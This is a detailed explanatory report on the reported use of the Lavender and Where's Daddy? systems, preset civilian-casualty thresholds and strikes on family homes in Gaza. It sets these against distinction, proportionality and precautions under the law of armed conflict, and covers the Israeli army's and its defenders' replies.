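# Civilian death thresholds and strikes on homes in Gaza: the Lavender and Where's Daddy reports

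## The reports and the law they put in question

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed the Gaza Strip, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took about 240 hostages into Gaza. Israel responded with an air campaign and, later that month, a ground invasion. Over the next three years Israeli officers and soldiers told journalists and filmmakers that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had set in advance how many civilians it could kill in a strike on a suspected militant, and that it had timed many strikes for when the suspect was at home. The IDF denies that it used fixed numbers instead of judging each strike individually.

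The bombing was far heavier than in Israel's earlier Gaza operations. The Israeli army said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first five days and struck 15,000 targets in the first 35, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. It struck roughly 430 targets a day, compared with 100 to 190 a day in the four large operations between 2008 and 2021. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Gaza's Government Media Office, part of the Hamas administration, had counted 14,800 dead by 23 November, the day before a week-long truce began, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women. The count did not separate fighters from civilians. The Israeli army estimated at the time that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants, which would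 be at most a fifth of the total.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call on 3 April 2024, gave the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian had received the accounts in advance and published *'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) the same day, so both articles rely on the same six officers. On 26 December 2024, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The documentary NAZA, whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, came out on 10 September 2026 with testimony from 24 soldiers and officers.

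The six officers described Lavender as software that uses surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to find traits shared by known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. People above a chosen cutoff became potential targets. The list grew and shrank as officers changed the cutoff, and Abraham reported that it held about 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved its sweeping use. A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the rate may differ at a lower cutoff. One officer said he spent "20 seconds" on each name, enough to confirm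 that the target was a man. The IDF rejects this description. In its reply, published by the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The British defence think tank RUSI pointed out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully check either version without access to the army's systems.

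### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The legal argument depends on three rules, whose fullest written form is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 protects civilians against attack, and Article 57 sets out what an attacker must do before attacking.

The rule of distinction allows attacks to be directed only at fighters and military objectives. Article 51 prohibits directing attacks at civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Lawfare's *Armed Conflict* describes a similar presumption in American doctrine, which requires commanders to treat a person as protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

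Lawyers disagree about when membership of an armed group makes someone a target at all times. The IDF treats membership of Hamas's military wing as sufficient, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would limit the rule to members whose continuous function is to fight. There is little dispute, even between the army and its critics, that Hamas fighters are lawful targets. The officer whom Abraham calls A. condemned the strikes on homes but also said that killing any Hamas soldier is "clearly permitted and legitimate" under international law. The questions under this rule are therefore mainly whether the man on the list was a fighter and how hard anyone tried to find out. Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that a 20-second check of a target's sex could never satisfy this rule.

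Proportionality concerns the other people in the house. Article 51 prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test compares the harm the commander expected with the advantage he anticipated when he decided to attack, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation.

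According to Defense Daily, an American aircraft dropped one bomb on a building in Mosul in March 2017 to kill two snipers. The blast set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike had not known they were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known, because his assessment of proportionality would have been "drastically different".

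Even so, ignorance is not a complete defence. In 2003 judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Under that test, a commander who expected a house to be empty has a weak defence if they could easily have learned that it was full and did not check.

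Neither article sets a numerical limit. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on the military advantage expected, and the two have no common unit. The same fifteen expected deaths might be lawful in a strike on a rocket crew about to fire at a town and unlawful in a strike on one off-duty guard. The treaty also ties the comparison to "an attack", and article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching it if they expect excessive harm. An army can therefore write guidance for a whole class of strikes, but its planners and commanders must still weigh each strike separately, considering its target and the civilians nearby.

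Precautions are the steps an attacker owes civilians even when the target is lawful and the expected harm is not excessive. Article 57 requires attackers to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive;
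- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

The rule depends heavily on the word "feasible," which means practicable at the time, with military considerations included. In Savage's *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, Pentagon officials cited warnings and changes of timing as examples of feasible precautions. Timing matters a good deal for the Gaza reports. If an army can strike a man on the road but waits until he is at home with his children, it has to explain that choice under this rule, whatever its estimate of proportionality. It also has to explain dropping an unguided bomb when a guided one was available.

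Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it accepts distinction, proportionality and the duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. It does not accept every clause of the Protocol as customary law. Israel's Supreme Court applied the customary rule of proportionality in its December 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It said that soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from his porch even if a neighbour or passer-by is harmed, but that bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents and passers-by would be disproportionate. The court said the hard cases lie between these extremes and must be judged individually. The army says it follows the same rules, so the dispute over the Gaza strikes is about what officers did and whether a preset number of acceptable civilian deaths replaced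 the judgment the rules require.

### What a casualty threshold is

A casualty threshold is a number of expected civilian deaths that an army sets in advance for a class of strikes. The Israeli officers described thresholds of 15 or 20 for a junior operative and more than 100 for some senior commanders, while the Israeli army says it uses its figures only to determine who must approve a strike. The practice is best documented in the US military.

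Applying a civilian death threshold requires an estimate of how many civilians a strike will kill. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of US briefing slides, reduces the estimation process to five questions. Planners first ask whether they have positively identified the target, whether civilians or protected buildings lie within the weapon's reach, and whether another weapon or method would spare them. If not, planners estimate how many civilians the attack will kill or injure. They then ask whether that harm is excessive and whether a higher command must make the decision.

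The casualty estimate itself is simple arithmetic:

casualties = affected area × population density × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1.0 or 0.25, depending largely on how close people are to the blast. Suppose 4,000 square feet of an apartment block lie within reach of the bomb, and planners assume three residents per 1,000 square feet at night. The estimate is 12 casualties with a factor of 1.0 and 3 with a factor of 0.25. A daytime estimate would use a different density. The slides describe the method as "not an exact science", and it leaves out weapon malfunctions, delivery errors and passersby.

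The American threshold was the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines it as the level above which a regional command must send a target to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review, unless the rules of engagement delegate that decision. With a cut-off of 10, a strike with the first estimate above would need that review and a strike with the second would not. On paper, the cut-off does not determine whether either strike is lawful. A strike expected to kill three people can be excessive if the target is trivial, and a strike above the cut-off can go ahead once a senior official approves it.

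On paper, the threshold for civilian deaths determined when a strike needed higher approval. In practice, it also served as clearance for strikes below it, and the higher approval could be a formality, judging from the history that the retired US Air Force officer Peter Gersten gave Defense Daily. On the first night of the Afghan war in October 2001, a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because he could not rule out that the four people around him were civilians. Gersten said commanders wanted a number settled beforehand so that lawyers "could be told to stand down". The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later limits depended on the target, and were 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. When Gersten needed to exceed his limit in the campaign against Islamic State, he called the head of Central Command, who by his account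 agreed every time.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-off in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. Some specialists in civilian harm regretted the decision. Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian casualties, told Defense Daily that lower cut-offs had coincided with better outcomes for civilians, and that having a number makes commanders think about people they cannot see. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, was less impressed with the cut-off because nobody compared the predicted deaths with the actual ones, so nobody knew whether the estimates were accurate. David Deptula, a retired general, complained that a limit of zero went well beyond what the law requires and gave the enemy time.

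Other armed forces use estimates more loosely. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as a support for decisions rather than a restrictive framework. Graham (2018) argued in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* that a cut-off is not in itself a crime, and that critics of the American version had overlooked the mental element that the statute of the International Criminal Court requires. The legality of a particular threshold depends on whether an officer still judges, for each strike below it, if the expected deaths are excessive for that target.

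### Israel's limits before the war

Israel had set such limits before, and much of that history was public before April 2024. In 2002 the air force bombed the home of Salah Shehade, then head of Hamas's military wing, killing him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children. Because of the outcry, when Hamas's top commanders met in a residential building in 2003, the army used only a quarter-ton bomb to spare the other residents, and the commanders escaped. In the 2008 war the army began destroying the family homes of senior Hamas officials, but said it did so only after warning the families to leave.

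+972 Magazine set out this record in its November 2023 investigation, which drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, several of whom spoke on condition of anonymity. The record does not show steady restraint before 7 October. During the 2014 war, strikes on family homes killed 606 people, about a quarter of all civilian deaths in 51 days of fighting, and a UN report the following year called the practice a potential war crime.

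Still, the sources said the army's limits had since loosened. Army files on houses in Gaza listed how many civilians a strike was expected to kill, under the heading "collateral damage". A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that in his time the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing. He said it would approve a strike on a house rated "Collateral Damage 5", meaning five expected civilian deaths, only if a senior commander was known to live there, and not always then. Another source said the number of civilian deaths the army would accept when targeting senior officials had risen from dozens in previous operations to hundreds.

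One source said that when the general directive became "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act on every target file with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. Based on his experience of earlier operations, the security official believed that the army could now mark the home of any Hamas military operative, whatever his rank. The investigation had no figures for how many operatives the strikes on homes had killed.

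## What the Israeli officers described

Before this war, the Israeli army reserved the term "human target" for senior militants. Its rules allowed it to kill these men at home, even with civilians nearby. Officers cross-checked the evidence against each man, found his address and worked out when he was home. They could do that for a few dozen people. After 7 October, according to the six anonymous officers who spoke to Abraham, the army applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. One officer said he was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a foot soldier, and nicknamed such men "garbage targets". The new list had tens of thousands of names, and officers turned to software to find the men on it.

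### Waiting for a man to come home

Lavender, which scored residents by likely membership of an armed group, supplied the names. To bomb someone the army also needed a place and a time, and the officers said that Where's Daddy? and similar programs provided them. Surveillance systems could link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house. The process then ran as follows:

1. An officer copied names from the target list into the tracking program.
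2. The program followed thousands of people at once.
3. When a man entered his family's house, the program sent an alert to a targeting officer.
4. The officer marked the house for bombing, subject to an estimate of how many civilians would die.
5. The air force bombed the house, usually at night.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes a common way of using phones to locate and identify targets, based on New York Times interviews with soldiers and officials. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address and, when the two roughly matched, recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to decide whether they had found the right man. How thoroughly they checked depended on the unit. Some officers wanted to hear the man talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three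 officers described units that counted a man as confirmed if Lavender listed him, which the army says was never its policy.

Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. In the first two weeks they entered several thousand people into the tracking system, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One of Abraham's sources said that within weeks they were tracking everyone Lavender had marked. Another source added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision to have made alone.

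The officers said the army bombed men at home because that was the easiest place to find them. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," said A., who added that the army did so "as a first option". The six agreed with the army that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools and keeps military assets near civilian buildings, and they blamed those tactics for many deaths. But several said the strikes on listed men routinely hit houses where no military activity was taking place. In those cases, the army's choice of when and where to strike put the family in danger.

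UN figures are consistent with this account. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families, an average of about 4.6 deaths per family. Many relatives evidently died together, though the figures don't show why the army hit each house.

The army also targeted the wrong people because it tracked phones, which residents often changed or handed to relatives. B., a senior officer, said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army then bombed that person at home with his family.

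Sometimes the target had left before the bomb fell. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family house when the target was not inside. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley reported a similar strike in mid-November 2023 on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. Nobody had checked the man's location in the seven hours before the strike, which killed two women but not him.

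According to Abraham's sources, the army also skipped its usual check after a strike when the target was a junior operative. Officers learned whether the building had collapsed, but often did not know whether they had killed the target or how many other people had died.

### Estimating who was inside

In earlier wars intelligence staff spent a lot of time establishing how many people were in a house before a strike. In this one, Abraham's sources said, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it according to how much of the neighbourhood the army believed had left:

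expected occupants = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood still present

If the army believed that half the neighbourhood had left, it counted a house of ten as five people. If the whole family had stayed, the strike endangered ten people, twice the estimate. If the family had also taken in ten relatives, it endangered twenty. The possible error grows as a district empties. When only a tenth of residents remain, the same house counts as one person. Under a limit of 20, officers could approve a strike on a building with 40 listed residents in a half-empty neighbourhood and kill all 40 if none of them had left.

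Such errors might cancel out across a whole neighbourhood, since an empty house would also count as five, but they are less likely to do so across the houses the army bombed. The tracking programs flagged houses a man had just entered, and a man is more likely to go home if his family is still there. The formula therefore probably undercounted most often in the houses where officers relied on it.

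Seventeen soldiers and officials described a similar model to the New York Times. Kingsley reported that the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. A family without electricity or a signal could appear to have fled. The model also did not account for people crowding together in wartime.

On 16 November 2023 a strike on the edge of Gaza City hit the Malaka family's house, where 16 people had lived before the war. If a fifth of the neighbourhood had remained, the formula would have given about three occupants. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people in the house, at least 42 of whom died. Gaza's phone network had failed several hours earlier, so even a search for the residents' phones might have found nobody. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel, so the case is evidence about the occupancy estimates,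 not about the tracking of men to their homes.

The army had better ways to check who was near a target. Officers sometimes hacked his phone to listen, or traced the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said they often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly for low-ranking targets early in the war. From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drones to look for civilians. According to internal assessments, little or no action followed for at least several weeks. Whether better checks were legally "feasible" depends partly on whether an army may bomb too fast to carry them out.

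### Unguided bombs for junior operatives

Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs against the junior operatives whom Lavender had marked. Guided weapons were in short supply, and "you don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people", said C., one of the officers. One source said the air force did not strike junior operatives in high-rises, because killing a man there without destroying the building would have required a costly "floor bomb". If a man lived in a building with only a few floors, officers could use an unguided bomb and kill everyone inside.

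In December 2023, CNN's *Nearly half of the Israeli munitions dropped on Gaza are imprecise*, by Bertrand and Lillis, reported an American intelligence estimate that 40 to 45 percent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used were unguided, or roughly 11,600 to 13,000. The estimate covers every kind of target, so it cannot confirm that the army kept unguided bombs for junior men. ABC News' *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza* added that the numbers would still suggest a historically high use of precision weapons for urban warfare.

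The IDF at first told CNN that it did not discuss the munitions it used. It later said that "skilled pilots and advanced systems" operated them, and that it chose each weapon according to the target, the operational need and the effort to limit civilian harm. A US official said that Israeli pilots released unguided bombs in a steep dive and that this made them about as precise as guided bombs. Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeter, replied that the accuracy of an unguided bomb can vary greatly from one moment to the next.

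Accuracy protects the neighbours much more than the family in the targeted house, because a bomb that lands where the pilot intended still destroys that house. C. said these attacks meant "literally destroying the whole house on top of its occupants". On 10 October 2023 a guided one-ton bomb killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, and, by his brother's count, 20 members of his extended family. The army had also struck his home in 2014, but it first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and nobody died.

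Two officers gave the New York Times another reason for the unguided bombs. They said the air force had used so many one-ton bombs that by November it was short of the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. The two explanations could both be true, because an army short of kits has a reason to save them for the targets it values most.

### The limits on civilian deaths

One of Abraham's sources put the limit for a junior operative at 20 civilians, and another at 15. The sources said it applied to every suspected junior militant, whatever his age or military importance, and that nobody weighed the advantage of killing a particular man against the expected harm. A. said, "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist." If these accounts are right, the army skipped the judgment that proportionality requires for each attack.

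B. said the limit on civilian deaths was 15 in the first week, though officers "didn't really count people" in the houses they bombed. It then fell to five, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. B. said the army later raised the limit again.

The other officers remembered the period differently. A. recalled that the limit was 20 for most of his service and was reduced only later. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted a week or two and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Some of these differences may come from when and where the officers served. Abraham quoted no written order that would settle them.

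The New York Times reported the contents of several orders, which it verified with officers who knew them. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with Israeli troops still fighting Hamas inside Israel, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. They could now attack the lowest-ranking fighters, as well as lookouts, small ammunition stores and money changers whom the army suspected of handling Hamas's funds. The same order made warning shots on roofs optional, and officers rarely used them afterwards. Israeli protocols have four levels of risk, allowing zero, up to five, up to ten or up to 20 civilian deaths. The highest level became standard, whereas in earlier Gaza wars the limit had rarely reached ten. A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat.

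At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October the high command also set a daily limit, allowing strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described this as a precaution to cap the number of strikes, while Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said officers might read it as a quota. The army removed the daily limit two days later. It would have been restrictive if it had stayed, because 25 strikes at the full per-strike limit of 20 civilians would have reached it, and the army was hitting about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks.

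On 5 November 2023 the army halved the limit for many junior targets. Officers now needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate danger to Israeli infantry. From late January they needed it for nearly every strike that endangered more than ten civilians, with an exception for strikes on Hamas's most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer.

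Kingsley's findings support the figure of 20 but do not include the drop to five that B. remembered. Kingsley also describes a limit on what an officer could approve without asking a superior, which is closer to the American cut-off than to the blanket allowance A. described. The permission was still very broad. Airwars, the British monitoring group, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere in the decade since its founding.

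The thresholds were far higher for senior commanders. "We had a calculation," said D., another of Abraham's sources, with one figure for a brigade commander and another for a battalion commander. On 2 December 2023 the army bombed Shuja'iya, in eastern Gaza City, saying its target was Wisam Farhat, the commander of Hamas's battalion there. "We knew that we would kill over 100 civilians," B. said. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem said that day's bombing killed dozens of people and buried hundreds in the ruins of dozens of buildings.

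One source said the army authorised a higher number of civilian deaths, about 300, in the strike on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. He said the army knew only roughly where Nofal was when it bombed several buildings in Al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October. A resident recalled about 50 bodies and 200 wounded on the first day of a five-day search. The death toll may have been well below 300, but the legal test concerns how many civilian deaths the army expected.

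Four officers involved in choosing targets told the New York Times that senior generals, and sometimes politicians, had occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them named Ibrahim Biari as one of the targets. Airwars estimated that the attack on him in late October killed at least 125 other people. In *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, another +972 and Local Call investigation carried by AURDIP, 15 intelligence officers described "triple-digit" approvals and close coordination with US officials over the expected casualties. One of Abraham's sources said senior commanders often hid in tunnels under civilian buildings, so that any airstrike on them would kill civilians. The army had less choice about when and where to strike these men than it had with a junior operative tracked to his home.

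### What NAZA adds

Abraham directed NAZA with Rachel Szor, and the film repeats much of his earlier reporting, as +972's deputy editor acknowledged in Reiff (2026), *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot*. Its most important addition is testimony about what officers could hear before they approved a strike. Intelligence officers said the army would launch an airstrike after hearing no more than "daddy's home" on a child's phone, Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*. One officer described hacking a 12-year-old girl's phone and then killing her, according to Tahir (2026), in *Inside the killing machine*.

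In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors recounted that another officer said he had known of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its evening, with a man talking to his wife or a baby crying, before he cleared the strike. *Naza* (Sales Ross, 2026) described a technician who authorised a strike on a house and then heard, over the same surveillance line, a three-year-old girl burn alive.

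This testimony raises a different legal problem from the faulty household estimates. Officers who relied on a poor estimate may have failed to take precautions, but those who could hear the family knew that civilians were there. The army would then have to show that the target was valuable enough to justify the expected civilian deaths.

According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026), the interviewees also said that the army counted those deaths by giving each potential strike a NAZA number, with no distinction between babies, children and adults. "Twenty Naza became a benchmark," says one man quoted in The National's *Naza review* (2026), a figure that matches the order of 7 October. Szor told Screen Daily that a system with 40,000 targets and at least 20 NAZA for each would "kill all the citizens there". Her figures give a theoretical maximum of 800,000 deaths at 20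 per target, about a third of Gaza's population, but many strikes would kill fewer people than the limit allowed.

The highest approval that the man quoted by The National could recall was 500 civilians for a single target. The New York Times also gave a figure of 500, but that was a daily total for all strikes. Sight and Sound's *NAZA* (2026) mentions an approval for 1,500. Viewers will be able to check the wording when the film streams free online, which is due to start on 7 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza documentary NAZA to stream free online from December 7*. Confirming that the army gave such approvals would require its records or further witnesses.

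When Abraham asked one interviewee whether civilians died because Hamas used them as human shields, the man called the idea "absurd" and said of the army's method that "it's just easier". He was more critical of the army than the six officers of 2024, who had blamed Hamas's tactics for many of the deaths. The directors go further and conclude that the killing itself was the aim. One of their interviewees supports them, saying he understood that "the objective is to destroy". But the man who called the method "easier" described an army that accepted the deaths of families because bombing homes was convenient.

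## What the army and its defenders answer

The army answered the Lavender reports on the evening they appeared, 3 April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). In its statement to the Guardian, the army said it used no AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one. It also said that the Lavender database was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that analysts had to apply the legal definition of a target and any stricter conditions in its directives.

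The army also rejected the idea of a standing allowance for civilian deaths. It said its procedures required an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected harm for each target, and that officers did not make these assessments "categorically". It said its policy of treating members of Hamas's military wing as lawful targets had not changed during the war. This statement is compatible with the six officers' account, because an army can regard foot soldiers as lawful targets for years before it starts bombing their homes.

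The army ended its statement by denying "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". It did not say whether it had tracked listed men to their houses or how many civilian deaths an officer could risk. It explained its use of thresholds only after the New York Times began asking about its orders.

### Thresholds as approval levels

In its December 2024 reply to the newspaper, the IDF said its directives "supplement and further restrict" what commanders may do, for reasons of policy, and never replace the law of armed conflict. On this view, a limit of 20 civilians restricts an officer beyond what the law already requires.

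In a much longer reply published on 26 January 2025, the IDF (2025) denied giving officers "sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike". It said every commander must assess proportionality for every strike, and that the thresholds determine which commander decides. When the estimate of civilian harm exceeds a certain figure, the decision moves to a higher level. The army called this standard practice in Western militaries, and as described, it resembles the American cut-off.

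Suppose officers expect a strike on a junior operative to kill 12 civilians, and a mid-ranking officer may decide on strikes that endanger up to 20. According to A., the strike can go ahead because 12 is below 20. According to the army, the limit only means that the officer need not call his superior. He must still judge whether 12 deaths would be excessive for this target, and refuse the strike if they would. If the estimate were 25, a more senior commander would have to make that judgment. The same written order could fit either account, depending on whether anyone made the judgment. The army also allowed for exceptions by writing that its regulations "do not generally authorize" an acceptable number of civilian deaths, but it did not explain what the exceptions were.

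The army was more specific about senior commanders, saying it had never authorised an attack that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. It said it had attacked senior figures while they were operating with lower-ranking militants from important military sites, and had accepted the possibility of multiple casualties because it expected a significant military advantage. The denial therefore does not cover a strike on a commander together with his men or his headquarters. The strike on Ibrahim Biari, which three officers gave as an example of an approval above 100, may have been such a strike.

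The army did not deny estimating how many people remained in a building from the evacuation rate of the neighbourhood. It referred to "occasional reliance" on this method and called the picture in the press partial and flawed. It said its methods had high accuracy rates, but gave no figures. It also said it used visual surveillance and careful timing when it could. Its main argument was that the law requires a commander to use the information reasonably available when he decides, and that in an intense war this information may be partial, wrong or out of date.

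The army gave a similar answer about warnings. It said it had dropped leaflets, broadcast over radio and social media, and in many cases telephoned people in the buildings it was about to hit. It said the law does not require a warning when a militant might escape or when there is no time, and never requires "roof-knocking", the use of small warning projectiles. A warning to the family would also alert the man the army wants to kill, so the exception for escape could apply to almost every strike on a man tracked to his house.

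### The argument from circumstances

The army defends its wider permissions first by pointing to the emergency of 7 October. By its count, about 3,000 militants invaded Israel, along with civilians from Gaza, while almost 3,000 rockets in a few hours put more than half of Israel's population under fire. The army feared that more attackers might come through the many breaches in the border fence, and it also feared an attack from the north. It said it had to strike thousands of fighters and military targets in a short time.

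The army then faced an enemy that had spent 16 years preparing. It described hundreds of kilometres of tunnels under nearly all of Gaza, tens of thousands of rockets and mortars, and fighters who used homes, hospitals, schools and UN facilities. It said Hamas had also tried to stop civilians from leaving areas of fighting.

A grave and immediate threat can increase the military advantage of a strike, so a commander may accept more civilian harm before it becomes legally excessive. Speed and concealment can also reduce the precautions that are feasible. The army argued that the law had stayed the same but the circumstances had changed, so it rejected comparisons with its earlier wars in Gaza. Those wars had aimed to weaken Hamas, while this one aimed to destroy it as a military force and a government. The army added that the law limits neither the number of lawful strikes nor their pace.

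The argument is most persuasive for the hours when militants were still inside Israel. It is harder to apply to a strike weeks later on a low-ranking man at home with his family, unless he was about to take part in an attack.

In making this case, the army conceded that the fighting on 7 October had severely strained command and control and "required an immediate adjustment" of its operational rules, although some decisions stayed with senior commanders. It kept adjusting the rules after it had cleared the attackers from Israeli territory. The army also acknowledged that some checks on who was in a building had not been feasible in "certain phases of the conflict", but said this did not violate the law. It did not say when those phases began or ended.

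The army also said that any unit that relied on Lavender alone to confirm a target would breach its protocols. It said it knew of no such cases, and suggested that the three officers who described them might not have known about a later check by a commander.

### A defence from outside the army

Two authors associated with JINSA, a US think tank that works on security and Israel, defended the thresholds more fully in The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*. After a visit to Israel during which the IDF briefed them on its operations, they had joined other retired American commanders in a JINSA report that found the army in "overall compliance" with the law of armed conflict. One of the two had also taken part in the High-Level Military Group, a panel of former senior officers that reached similar conclusions. Their view of how Israeli commanders behave therefore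 rests partly on what the army told them, but their argument about what a threshold means doesn't depend on the army's account.

The two accepted that the army had let lower-level commanders approve strikes with a higher expected civilian toll than before, but they objected to the suggestion that the new number was a quota or a sign of indifference. They described a threshold as a precaution that passes the decision to someone with more experience and a wider view of the campaign as the danger to civilians grows. A strike above the threshold may still be lawful. By the same reasoning, the army cannot prove that a strike was lawful by showing that it stayed within the limit.

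They also argued that the value of killing one enemy can vary greatly. Killing a commander may disrupt many fighters, so an officer acting in good faith may accept more civilian deaths to kill him. They cited Hezbollah, writing that Israel achieved its aims by wearing down the group's command network, without the catastrophic escalation that JINSA's own experts had predicted. This reasoning supports high limits for some commanders, but it counts against a limit of 15 or 20 for a junior operative, whose death would usually bring much less advantage.

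They also objected that The New York Times described strikes that killed many people but not the proposals that commanders had cancelled or suspended. Without those cases, readers cannot tell how often an officer looked at a strike within his limit and refused it. That is a fair criticism, and figures showing many refusals would help the army's case considerably.

The two wrote that armies routinely delegate decisions to tactical commanders in campaigns as large as the one Israel was preparing, a ground campaign with up to five divisions, about 100,000 troops, against 35,000 to 40,000 fighters in 24 battalions. They added that Israel's keeping any limits at all suggested a continuing commitment to precautions. They regarded the roof-knocking of earlier wars as more than most law-abiding armies do, so in their view its decline did not mean that Israel had fallen below the legal standard.

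Another defender, Neustein (2026), assumed in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* that the software produced targets, which the army denies. She argued that analysts working by hand could not have produced tens of thousands of targets in weeks. With hostages in tunnels and allies pressing Israel to finish quickly, she wrote, the alternative to Lavender was to flatten whole areas.

### Replies to NAZA

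The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September 2026, the day after its premiere. It said nobody could verify who the anonymous interviewees were or whether they had served in the army, and that some of their claims about strategy were beyond the knowledge of junior soldiers. It added that military orders required soldiers, including the people in the film, to report any violation of the law they witnessed.

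Three days later the army called one man's claim that it had approved a strike risking 500 civilian deaths "completely false", according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The army said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in which it expected to kill anything near that number. It did not give the highest number it had approved.

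The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* added, from the army's side, that the air force had sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians unexpectedly came close to the target. The newspaper had reported earlier that the army's figure for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, when it sets one, never means automatic approval. The IDF acknowledged to the newspaper that mistakes were more likely in chaotic operations such as the June 2024 rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani, when a rescue vehicle got stuck and the army had only minutes to respond.

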